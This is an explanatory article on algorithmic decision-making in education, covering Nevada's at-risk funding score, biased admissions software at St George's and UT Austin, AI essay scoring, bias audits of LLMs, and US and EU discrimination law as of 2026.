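Tanner and colleagues argue that a measure tied to graduation will target graduation better than a broad category such as poverty. They are right if the state's aim is to raise the graduation rate. Such a measure also fits state law, which since 2023 has defined at-risk students as the 20% of students most in need of help "to graduate".

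A limited budget justifies limiting how many students qualify, but it doesn't justify choosing graduation as the target. The same law allows the State Board to consider whether students are poor or fall short of academic standards. The state could have arrived at a similar number of students by, for example, counting directly certified students with low test scores.

### Unstable funding and a secret formula

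Schools also object that the list of at-risk students changes too much from year to year. Tanner and colleagues found that 47% of the 63,047 students who brought at-risk funding in 2022–23 no longer did so a year later. Nearly 17,000 had moved above the cut-off, and most of the others had left Nevada's public schools. If the state had used direct certification to identify at-risk students, only 28% would have left the count.

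The number of at-risk students statewide fell by less than 4%, because other students replaced most of those who left the list. The change was much larger in some districts. Washoe County, which includes Reno, lost 36% of its at-risk students but would have lost only 7% with direct certification. In Clark County, the number barely changed but would have fallen by 5% with direct certification.

In *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* (May 2026), Educate Nevada Now says that Clark County's school district lost $36 million in at-risk funding during the past school year. It argues that the system punishes success, because a student who improves with extra help no longer brings in the money that paid for that help. This is a real flaw, but the 17,000 students who moved above the cut-off did not all improve this way. A student close to the cut-off can cross it through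 a small change in attendance, or because other students' scores have fallen.

Because a fixed fifth of students count as at risk, the share also cannot measure whether need is rising or falling. It would stay the same if every student in Nevada became much more likely to graduate, or if a recession or another pandemic set everyone back.

The secrecy makes the scores harder to challenge. According to Educate Nevada Now, members of the funding commission asked in 2022 who had chosen the cut-offs, and the education department replied that the information was proprietary. The Nevada Independent reported that principals did not know which 75 factors went into the score. In Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*, a state legislator objected to distributing public money this way. A principal who suspects a mistake cannot recalculate the score, just as the teachers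 in Houston could not recalculate theirs.

### Attempts to replace the measure

In March 2024 the funding commission voted to remove the one-fifth limit from state law and let the State Board decide every two years how many students should qualify. The legislature did not adopt the change in its 2025 session. Amanda Morgan, the director of Educate Nevada Now, helped draft that year's main education bill, SB 460. She told a State Board subcommittee that an early version had removed the limit. Lawyers restored it because the budget had already set the weight, and adding students would have diluted it, according to the minutes of the Nevada State Board of Education's *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting* (2025).

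SB 460 instead required the commission to review how the state identifies at-risk students and to have a third party check the method. The budget bill, SB 500, prevented any new measure from taking effect before the 2026–27 school year, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *2025 Session Board Impacts* (2025).

The subcommittee spent the summer and autumn of 2025 looking for a replacement. In August its members criticised the GRAD score as unstable and hard to understand, and the department presented models that combined direct certification with low test scores. These models would count some poor students even if they were likely to graduate, but would still exclude poor students who did well in tests. Members also worried about kindergarten and other grades without test results. Minutes from the Nevada State Board of Education show that in October they asked for further analyses,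 including one that would count low-scoring students whatever their family income. They had not yet agreed on a definition.

Educate Nevada Now wants the state to count all directly certified students. The Commission on School Funding heard in December 2025 that most other states base their at-risk funding mainly on family poverty. Educate Nevada Now expects the formula to cover a total of 90,000 to 100,000 students under its proposal, after removing those with other funding, while Tanner and colleagues put the total above 140,000. Either way, the state would have to spend more or pay less per student.

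The score was still in use in May 2026, when Educate Nevada Now described Nevada as the only state to base funding on such a model. That month, the Commission on School Funding listed four possible subjects for the one bill it may propose for the next regular session (*Bill Draft Request*, 2026). One was the one-fifth limit. Another was allowing more than one funding weight per student, which the commission had supported in February if the state provided more money. In November, *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (Hernandez, 2026) reported that state and district officials were proposing changes to the wider formula to give districts with falling enrolment more stable funding.

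## Algorithms in university admissions

Nevada's model predicts a student's eventual outcome, whereas admissions software has often predicted what a university's own selectors would decide about an applicant. If the selectors were prejudiced, an accurate prediction repeats their prejudice. An early example comes from a London medical school.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, began writing a program to do the first round of selection. The school received 2,000 to 2,500 applications a year for 150 places. Staff rejected about three quarters of applicants on the written form alone and made offers to about 70% of those they interviewed, so the first round decided most applications. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues judged the forms, then wrote rules to imitate them. According to IEEE Spectrum's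 *Untold History of AI*, he hoped to save time and make selection more consistent.

He adjusted the program until, in 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988). By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Applicants with non-European names lost 15 points, and women lost three points on average.

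Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in November 1986. Collier (2020) recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that he saw an administrator, William Evans, using the program. Collier asked Evans to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman, leaving everything else the same. The score rose from 19 to 37, and the 18-point difference equals the two penalties combined. High scores counted against applicants, so the white man would have been interviewed and the non-white woman rejected. Evans had raised concerns in 1984, but his manager had told him to keep the matter confidential.

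Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. In February 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race, or up to 240 over the four years in which the program did the selecting. The school tried to contact those affected and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The commission decided not to serve the school with a formal notice.

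### Why agreement with the selectors was the fault

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only copied a bias the selectors already had. Franglen had similarly told an internal review that the disputed rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The school's administrators took the program's close match with the panel as proof that a program could replace human selectors.

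The program's match with the selectors' gradings was not good evidence for the program, because the selectors were unfair. A rule that penalised foreign names brought its gradings closer to theirs, and a program without that rule would have looked less accurate.

The agreement rate was also too coarse to reveal the prejudice. Suppose a fair program had made the same decisions as the selectors, except that it interviewed the 60 applicants whom prejudice kept out and rejected the 60 who took their places. It would have agreed with the selectors on about 1,880 of 2,000 applicants, or 94%. IEEE Spectrum describes the 1979 result as 90–95% agreement, so a fair program and a prejudiced one could both have passed the test.

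The makeup of the school's student body did not reveal the discrimination either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But a school that attracts many minority applicants can admit more of them than its rivals and still discriminate, and nobody knew what proportion of applicants were from minorities. The commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form. It also said that staff who use a program to help select students have a duty to find out what is in it.

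The program made the discrimination much easier to prove. Collier could change an applicant's race and sex and see the effect at once, whereas a human selector who judged the same form twice would remember it. Other medical schools may have been just as prejudiced without leaving a set of rules for the commission to examine.

### GRADE at the University of Texas

A quarter of a century after the commission's finding, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a system that learned its rules from past decisions, whereas Franglen had written his by hand. Waters and Miikkulainen built it for the department's doctoral programme and describe it in *GRADE* (2013). Applications had almost tripled since the early 1990s, and giving every file at least two full reviews would have taken an estimated 700 hours of staff time.

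GRADE learned from 1,467 applications made between 2009 and 2012. The label was whether the committee had admitted the applicant, not how well the student later did. The system converted each file into 427 features, multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results to get a total, s. It then calculated

chance of admission = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Training looked for the weights that minimised

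prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The second term penalizes nonzero weights, so the algorithm sets a weight to zero unless the feature improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Only 58 of the 427 features kept a nonzero weight.

Undergraduate grades and the university an applicant had attended mattered a lot. An average of B+ or lower, or a score below the 80th percentile on the quantitative part of the GRE, made admission very unlikely. Very high grades from a university that faculty members considered "elite" gave a further boost. Words such as "best", "award" and "research" in recommendation letters predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection. Applicants' statements of purpose did not improve the predictions, so Waters and Miikkulainen left them out.

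The system also used the department's past decisions about applicants from the same university. In simplified form, it estimated

admission rate = (a + earlier applicants admitted) ÷ (a + b + all earlier applicants)

where a and b supply a starting guess for universities with little or no history. If a is 0.5 and b is 4.5, a university that has never sent an applicant gets a rate of 10%. One with 20 admitted out of 60 gets 32%, and one with none admitted out of ten gets 3%. If the committee had rejected those ten because it underrated a historically Black university, the next applicant from there would start with a lower score.

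### How staff used the scores

GRADE converted its predictions to the scale from 0 to 5 that reviewers used, and listed each applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes. In 2013 the scores determined how closely the committee read each file:

| GRADE score | Applications | First reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Quick check |
| Above 3.83, up to 4.4 | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Quick check |

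In a quick check, the reviewer looked for information the model did not have, such as publications, awards and the reputation of the letter writers. A reviewer who disagreed with the score did a full review. Borderline files got a second round of reviews, and the whole committee met to make the final decisions. A quick check took about a fifth as long as a full review. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the new process took 145 hours instead of 549.

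The department admitted 92 of the 588 applicants that year. GRADE predicted 87.1% of the decisions correctly, but its makers acknowledge that predicting rejection for every applicant would have been correct 84.4% of the time. GRADE was more useful for finding clear rejections, since it could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes.

Even that result is hard to interpret, because the reviewers had seen the scores. If GRADE underrated an applicant and a reviewer accepted the score after four minutes, the rejection counted as a correct prediction. Reviewers did sometimes overrule the system. The largest disagreements were over applicants whom GRADE scored between 1 and 2 and reviewers scored between 2 and 4. But Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that a low score would inevitably affect how a reviewer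 saw the file.

### What a weight of zero proves

GRADE's developers answered the charge of bias better than Franglen did. In a separate experiment, they gave the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin, and it assigned all three a weight of zero. They concluded that the department's decisions were based on academic merit.

The experiment is some evidence against a direct penalty like the one at St George's. A penalty of that size would probably have led the algorithm to give the relevant features a nonzero weight, provided enough women and minority applicants had applied for it to detect the effect. But a weight of zero means only that a feature did not improve the predictions enough to justify including it. Graduate-school grades also got a weight of zero, and that doesn't show that the committee never considered them.

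Other features could also have acted as proxies for gender and ethnicity, making those two redundant. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed cited women's colleges, historically Black universities and the different words that referees use about men and women as examples.

Comparing scores and errors between groups would have been a more direct test. Manish Raghavan, a researcher at Cornell who studies algorithmic bias, said he was surprised that no one seemed to have done such an audit. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether GRADE produced different outcomes for different groups.

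### Why the department dropped GRADE

The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, but few people outside it had heard of the system until December. That month, Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, criticised GRADE on Twitter the day before Waters and Miikkulainen gave an online talk about it to Maryland's physics department. During the talk, the Texas department tweeted that it had phased the system out because it was aware of "the potential to encode bias".

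The university's graduate school then gave a different reason in a statement published by Texas Standard, saying that changes in data and software had made GRADE increasingly difficult to maintain. It added that GRADE had never made admissions decisions, because at least one faculty member evaluated applicants at every stage. Both reasons may be true, but the only evidence for either is the university's own statements, and the tweet came while the department was being criticized for bias.

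Miikkulainen defended the system in The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). He said that few techniques for measuring bias had been available in 2013 and that, as far as they could measure it, "the process did not add biases". This may well be right, but St George's could have said the same about its own system. A system trained to copy a committee can add no bias and still reproduce the committee's mistakes. It can also prolong them, because a department that retrains the system on recent decisions will include some that its scores influenced.

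### What essays reveal about income

GRADE did not use what applicants wrote about themselves, which many American colleges consider essential. In holistic review, staff read essays alongside grades and other records to judge the whole person, and supporters hope that this gives poorer applicants a fairer chance than test scores do. Two studies suggest that essays contain much of the same information about family income as test scores.

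In *AI and Holistic Review*, Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues (2019) trained three kinds of model to predict, from a single essay, an applicant's gender and whether their family income was above or below the median of about $43,000. They used 283,676 essays by 93,136 applicants to an unnamed selective public university system. All the applicants identified as Latinx, so differences between ethnic groups could not explain the results.

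The models correctly predicted applicants' family income for 63% to 69% of essays, compared with 50% by guessing. They correctly predicted gender for 70% to 80%, compared with 58% by always choosing the more common gender. Simple models did nearly as well as a neural network, so most of the information was in individual words. Applicants from poorer families used "undocumented" 6.5 times as often as those from richer families, and wrote more about rent and bills. Applicants from richer families wrote more about scouting, rowing and Switzerland. Women used "softball" about 41 times as often as men.

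A model that gets income wrong for a third of essays is a poor way to identify an individual applicant's background, but the link between essays and income can still affect scores across a whole pool. If a scorer gives slightly more credit for a trip to Switzerland than for helping to pay the rent, richer applicants will score higher on average, even though the scorer is not given their income.

Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income and SAT scores*, compared application essays with the SAT, an admissions test that critics call a "wealth test". They used 238,892 essays by 59,723 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. They joined each applicant's four essays, of up to 350 words each, into one document.

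They measured content by grouping words that tend to occur together into 70 topics, and style by counting 89 features such as punctuation, pronouns and types of word. They then tested how well each set of measures predicted family income for applicants whose data they had not used to fit the model.

| Information used | Share of variation in income explained |
|---|---|
| Essay topics | 16.1% |
| Essay style | 12.9% |
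| Total SAT score | 11.9% |
| SAT mathematics | 12.0% |
| SAT reading and writing | 8.3% |

Applicants from richer families wrote more on a topic the researchers called "seeking answers", with words like "question", "book" and "research", while those from poorer families wrote more about tutoring and time management. These topics were more closely related to SAT scores than to income, with correlations of +0.57 for "seeking answers" and −0.40 for time management. Essays and SAT scores remained related among applicants with similar family incomes, so income does not fully explain the relationship.

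The finding was timely because the University of California decided in May 2021 to stop considering SAT scores. An application without test scores is still related to income if it includes essays.

However, the comparison exaggerates how much essays favour the rich relative to the SAT. An SAT score is a single number that a college can use directly, whereas no admissions officer would combine 70 measures of essay content in whatever way best predicted income, as the model did. Alvero and colleagues also did not have the ratings that staff gave the essays, so they could show that essays contain clues to income, but not that readers reward those clues. A reader could even use them to give a poorer applicant more credit for the same achievement.

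### AI readers in 2026

Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported in January that admissions departments across the United States were turning to AI for help with application essays and transcripts, and named Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology among the colleges adopting it. These systems judge the quality of an essay, unlike the detectors that some colleges run on applications to check whether AI wrote the text.

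At Virginia Tech, an AI system and human readers score each essay on a 12-point scale, and another person steps in if the scores differ by more than two points (Shimabukuro, 2026, written with the help of the LLM Claude). The university expects to save at least 8,000 hours of staff time a year, but this estimate doesn't measure accuracy or fairness. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has used automated scoring for longer, since before the release of ChatGPT.

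The two-point rule is a sensible way to catch large errors, such as when the software badly misjudges a good essay, but it is much less effective against a small, consistent bias. Suppose a human reader gives two essays an 8, and the AI gives the first an 8 and the second a 6 because of its plainer style. The scores for the second essay differ by only two points, so nobody else reads it. If the college averages the two scores, the first applicant gets an 8 and the second a 7. The same could happen to thousands of applicants who write in that style, without any of their essays getting an extra reading.

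The college would already have the data to detect this. For each group of applicants, it could average the AI's score minus the human's. An average near zero for one group and −1 for another would reveal a problem that the two-point rule had missed. As with the scoring of school essays, the comparison cannot detect a prejudice that the AI and the human readers share. A college could look for one by comparing the scores with admitted students' later results, but it would have no results for the applicants it rejected.

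An Ontario university is combining human and AI assessment differently. So many of its applicants have averages in the mid-to-high 90s that grades hardly separate them. Tech Newsday's *Ontario university uses AI and alumni to review competitive applications* reports that alumni volunteers use a fixed guide to score applicants' forms, with identifying information removed, and that the university is adding a separate AI assessment. Removing names prevents the crudest discrimination, of the kind at St George's, but does less to hide income, which the California essays revealed without any names.

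Colleges could also use machine learning earlier in the process, to decide which applications staff read together. They have traditionally divided large pools by test score, but the scores may be biased, and many applicants don't submit them where tests are optional. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims explore replacing test scores with a model that uses a wider range of information from the application. If such a model learns from past admissions decisions, it will have the same weakness as GRADE, however many kinds of information it uses.

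### Testing an LLM as an admissions officer

A college can repeat Collier's test on an LLM by submitting the same application many times, changing only the applicant's stated sex, race or family income. It should also test less direct clues, such as a name, a postcode or a part-time job. In the grading experiments, hints about family income affected some LLMs but not others, so a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for another.

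Small scoring differences matter more in admissions than in ordinary marking because a selective college accepts only the top of the range. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 10% of applicants score high enough to be admitted. If an LLM marks one group down by a tenth of a standard deviation, only 8.4% of that group will reach the cut-off. The group loses about one in six of its places because of a gap that would look trivial in average scores. An audit should therefore report who would be admitted as well as the average scores.

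Results by income need more interpretation than results by race or sex. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) examines how LLMs weigh socioeconomic factors in college admissions. Suppose two applicants have the same SAT score, one from a wealthy suburb and the other from a poor family at a school with few advanced courses. An LLM that ranks the second applicant higher fails a test that requires identical treatment. But many colleges want their human readers to do this, because they consider the same score a greater achievement in harder circumstances. A college has to decide how much allowance to make for hardship before an audit can show whether the LLM makes too much or too little. Colleges have far less freedom to set such a policy for race since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions.

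As with essay marking, changing one fact at a time misses differences that arise from the rest of the application, so a college also needs to test on real records. Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, did this with a predictive model built from six years of admissions data.

### The House committee's inquiry

On 7 September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce (2026) wrote to the Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress, to ask how colleges use AI in admissions. Mitchell (2026), in *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*, quotes a passage showing that the request also covers the scholarships colleges award. The letter does not demand records from particular universities.

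The committee noted that applicants and parents were worried about whether colleges that use AI consider applications fairly. It also noted that some colleges had said publicly that AI only supplements human review and does not make admissions decisions.

Texas likewise said that a person looked at every file GRADE scored. That was accurate, but three quarters of applicants initially got only a quick check because of their scores. "Human review" can mean anything from a full reading to a glance at a number, so applicants learn very little from the phrase. The Government Accountability Office could learn more by asking colleges how long staff spend on each file, how often they change the AI's score, and whether either figure differs between groups of applicants.

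## Discrimination law on school algorithms in the United States and Europe

Whether an unequal result is unlawful depends on the country, the protected attribute and often what the people behind the system intended. American and European law both forbid schools from treating students worse because of their race. Since July 2026, however, they have differed sharply on neutral rules that happen to hurt one racial group more than another.

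### Intent and effect

Intentional discrimination means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, with or without ill will. St George's did this when it marked applicants down for non-European names, even though Franglen only wanted to copy his colleagues' judgements.

Disparate impact concerns the effect of a neutral policy. According to EducationCounsel (2026), a consultancy on education law and policy, a racial gap alone never violated the federal rule for American schools. The gap had to be significant, and the policy causing it had to either serve no legitimate purpose or have an equally good alternative that would produce a smaller gap.

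Suppose a district uses a model to choose students for advanced mathematics. The model does not use race, but it does use the average test score at each student's primary school. It selects 30% of white students and 12% of Black students. A version without the school average would select 28% and 20%, and the students it selected would do just as well in the course. Under the effects test, the district would have to switch to the second version.

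If the law bans only intentional discrimination, a parent has to prove that the district included the school average at least partly to keep Black students out. Proving that the district knew about the gap is not enough. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans, who were nearly all men, the Supreme Court held that discrimination is intentional only if the decision-maker acted "because of" an unequal effect, not merely "in spite of" it. Developers usually choose inputs because they improve accuracy, so most school models involve no such intent.

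### Federal rules on race from 1964 to 2026

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all public schools and most colleges. *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026) reports that the first Title VI regulations, also from 1964, referred to the discriminatory "effect" of a school's conduct. In 1971 the Supreme Court accepted a disparate impact claim in an employment case, Griggs v. Duke Power. The company had required diplomas and test scores that excluded many Black workers, and had not shown that either predicted job performance. The new Education Department adopted its own rules against discriminatory effects in 1980.

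In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that individuals could not sue to enforce the Title VI rules against unintended discriminatory effects. A family could still complain to the Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights, which could investigate and demand changes.

The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard largely ended the use of race in admissions. The case concerned the open use of race, not neutral rules with unequal effects (disparate impact), but the Justice Department later used it to argue against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allowed. That December, the Justice Department removed the provisions on discriminatory effects from its own Title VI rules.

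The Education Department announced on 23 July 2026 that it was doing the same, and its rule took effect the next day. The law firm Nixon Peabody's alert *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026) explains that the civil rights office can no longer act against a school solely because of a neutral policy's effects. Sandoval had already barred individuals from suing to enforce the department's Title VI rules on such effects, so nobody can now use those rules to challenge an algorithm whose racial effect was unintended.

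A court could still restore the provisions. The department issued the rule without asking for public comment, relying on an exemption for grant-related matters. Nixon Peabody expected challengers to argue that the exemption did not apply.

### The department's reasons and the critics' replies

The department's best argument is that its regulations on discriminatory effects went further than Title VI, the statute behind them. In Sandoval, the Supreme Court called it "beyond dispute" that Title VI itself covers only intentional discrimination. But the court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid, and they stayed in place for another 25 years.

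The department also argued that the rules pushed schools to consider race to keep their numbers balanced, which the 2023 ruling makes constitutionally doubtful. In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Education said the rules had allowed "demographic data alone" to establish a violation. EducationCounsel calls this a mischaracterisation, because the test also covered a policy's purpose and the alternatives. Catherine Lhamon, who ran the civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Walsh and Sawchuk that the office had found no unjustified impact in some discipline cases.

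A district may still change its behaviour without losing a case. If an investigation would be expensive, the district may find it cheaper to even out the numbers between groups, whatever caused the gap. The department's point about incentives is therefore stronger than its description of the test.

Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned the repeal in a joint statement, *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (National Center for Youth Law, 2026). They argued that discrimination is not always explicit and that the effects test removed unjustified barriers. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund told Walsh and Sawchuk that the rules had influenced schools even when the government did not enforce them, because districts wrote their policies with the test in mind.

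Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that the repeal came just as research was showing that AI in schools was "unintentionally harming students", K-12 Dive reported. An effects test can address unintentional harm, which a ban on intentional discrimination usually cannot.

### Sex, disability and employment

The July rule changed only the regulations on race, colour and national origin. Title IX still forbids sex discrimination in federally funded education, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act still forbid disability discrimination.

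Some of these rules have their own effects tests. A long-standing Title IX regulation bars many colleges from using an admissions criterion that disadvantages one sex, unless it validly predicts success and no fairer alternative is available. The Section 504 regulations forbid methods of administration that have a discriminatory effect on disabled people. The July rule did not change either, so a college could have to justify an admissions model that disproportionately rejects women but not one that disproportionately rejects Black applicants.

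The department has made limited cuts to these protections. In July it withdrew 1979 guidelines on race, sex and disability in vocational education. In September it formally removed a 2024 Title IX rule protecting LGBTQ+ students, which courts had already blocked (Modan, 2026, *Education Department takes 2024 Title IX rule off the books*).

Disability law can also require a school to treat a student differently. The department's 2024 AI guidance gave the example of a gifted programme's test, in which software sets harder questions for students who answer quickly. A student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder is entitled to extra time but does not get it, so the software gives him easier questions and a lower score. The school cannot defend this by showing that it applied the same rule to everyone, because it owed him an adjustment.

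Teachers now have one protection that students lack. Nixon Peabody notes that individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. A Black teacher could use Title VII to challenge a rating model that caused a disproportionate number of Black teachers to lose their jobs. Houston's teachers instead relied on due process, which does not require proof of a gap between groups.

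### Two examples from the 2024 guidance

The Office for Civil Rights released *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 20 November 2024, according to the law firm Cooley (2024). The document described 21 hypothetical cases that could justify opening an investigation, and it created no new law.

In one case, a school uses software to predict which students will commit a serious offence. It learns from the school's discipline records, and the school has long punished Black students more often and more harshly than others in similar situations. Race is not an input, but Black students tend to get high risk scores, which lead to heavier punishments. When parents complain, the principal tells them to trust the software because it has no information about race.

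In the other case, a high school's software predicts which students will drop out, using attendance, discipline, the number of parents at home and whether the student belongs to a racial or ethnic minority. It puts red flags beside those students' names on class lists. An assistant principal then excludes the flagged students from college visits, believing the visits would be wasted on them.

The guidance analysed both examples as different treatment, not disparate impact. Investigators would ask whether the school had treated similar students differently by race, whether it had a legitimate reason, and whether that reason was a pretext. Repealing the effects test therefore did not remove the legal basis for either example.

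The dropout flag easily fits the test because race is an input. The discipline score is a harder case because the software applies one formula to everyone. The different treatment happened earlier, when staff punished Black students more harshly and so created the records used to train the model. A parent could argue that the school was knowingly continuing its own discrimination through the software. If a company had trained the model on other districts' records, that argument would be much weaker, and a disparate impact claim would have been the natural alternative.

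Correcting the score by race would now also carry legal risk. *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (Ma, 2026) reports that the department has told schools it is illegal to consider race in discipline policies, even if they suspend one racial group more often.

### When the department withdrew the guidance

The U.S. Department of Education had withdrawn the guidance by 15 April 2026, when an archived copy carried an undated notice that the department had "formally rescinded" it. A personal blog, Who-cester's *How AI violates civil rights* (2025), suggests that the administration had taken the guidance down by August 2025, but removing a document from a website does not necessarily mean formally withdrawing it.

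On 3 December 2026 the department announced that it was rescinding 118 guidance documents. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that they included a Biden administration document on AI bias. This was probably the 2024 guidance, because the subject matches and most of the other Biden-era AI publications listed in State of Connecticut's *2025 US Department of Education Publication Archive* were planning guides and toolkits. A toolkit on the "safe, ethical, and equitable" use of AI is another possible match. The department also opened a searchable archive of rescinded documents that day (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds ‘Outdated’ Guidance Docs*), so the December list may have recorded a withdrawal that had already happened. Whichever document was listed, the 2024 guidance was withdrawn before December 2026.

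The withdrawal did not exempt AI from civil rights law, because the guidance had only explained how existing statutes applied. But schools lost the department's clearest account of what might prompt an investigation. The December list also included a document explaining that schools could investigate racial disparities under Title VI, according to *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026). Schools must still keep compliance data and give it to the department on request, so they can check a model's results by race. Nixon Peabody adds that such data may help a school defend itself against a claim of intentional discrimination.

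### State laws

Some states have their own effects tests, which the federal repeal leaves in place. The law firm Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states where institutions may face such obligations. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets individuals sue public bodies over methods with a discriminatory effect, whereas Sandoval bars such suits under Title VI. Students' protection against an unintentionally biased model therefore depends partly on where they live. The federal government may contest these state laws, although it cannot repeal them by executive order alone. Executive Order 14281 told the Justice Department to look for legal weaknesses in state disparate-impact rules, and a second order, in December 2025, targeted state laws on AI.

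### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination," and individuals can sue over it. A European Union directive of 2000 bans it in education on grounds of race or ethnic origin, unless the rule or practice in question pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, applied the same idea to school testing in D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic (2007). Czech authorities had used psychological tests to place children in special schools with a reduced curriculum. By the applicants' figures, about half of Roma pupils in the city of Ostrava attended such schools, compared with under 2% of other pupils. The court found discrimination without requiring proof of intent.

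Britain bans indirect discrimination too, and its public sector equality duty also requires public bodies to look for problems in advance. Under the Equality Act 2010, these bodies, which include state schools and Ofqual, must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though nobody had proved that it was. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret, but the court held that commercial secrecy did not release the police from their duty. A school that buys a risk score whose workings are secret could face the same problem. But the duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision, so a body that has properly considered a gap between groups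 may still decide to accept it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems before anyone has complained of discrimination. It classes four educational uses of AI as high-risk:

| Use listed in the Act | Example |
|---|---|
| Deciding admission or assigning people to institutions | A model that ranks university applicants |
| Evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer learning | Automated essay scoring |
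| Assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access | A model that places students in advanced courses |
| Monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests | Proctoring software |

Software that evaluates teachers can be high-risk under the Act's rules on employment. An AI-text detector that checks homework is harder to classify, because the fourth category mentions only tests. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers students' emotions, for example from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

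Providers, the companies or public bodies that develop a high-risk system, must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them. They must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

A school that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor how it works, and tell students when it helps make decisions about them. Public institutions must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so a provider could meet these duties and still sell a model with unequal error rates.

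These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has delayed them to 2 December 2027. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them. A state school could therefore use an existing model until August 2030 before the duties apply, and a private school might be able to use one indefinitely.

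The amending law also makes it easier to test for bias. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which makes it hard to measure gaps between groups. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The amendment extends this permission to other AI systems and models. Anyone using the permission must first consider whether less sensitive or synthetic data would work, limit access to the data and delete them promptly. Orrick points out that the change permits bias testing but does not require it.

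### Would Wisconsin's dropout system be unlawful?

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used race as an input to predict which students would graduate on time. Under most of the discrimination laws covered here, whether such a system is legal depends heavily on whether it uses race as an input.

| Law | DEWS with race as an input | The same system without race |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law on race since July 2026 | Probably unlawful | Lawful unless someone intended the gap |
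| US federal effects test before July 2026 | Probably unlawful as intentional discrimination | Open to investigation |
| EU and British discrimination law | Probably unlawful | Unlawful if the state could not justify the gap |
| EU AI Act | Depends on how schools use the scores | Depends on how schools use the scores |
| British equality duty | Breached if the state never properly considered the gap | Breached if the state never properly considered the gap |

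Two students with identical records could get different DEWS scores because one was Black and the other white. American courts treat a public body's explicit use of race as suspect whatever its purpose, and they apply the same standard under Title VI. Wisconsin would need a compelling reason and would have to show that it could not achieve its aim without using race. Raising graduation rates might be a good enough reason, but it would be difficult to show that using race was necessary, since DEWS might have been nearly as accurate without it. The state could argue that counsellors decided whom to help, but this would be convincing only if the scores had little influence on them.

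DEWS would probably be lawful under current federal rules if it did not use race as an input, even with the same racial gap in false alarms. Under the old effects test, investigators could have objected that it ranked white students ahead of others at equal risk. Recalibrated scores would have been an alternative with a smaller disparity.

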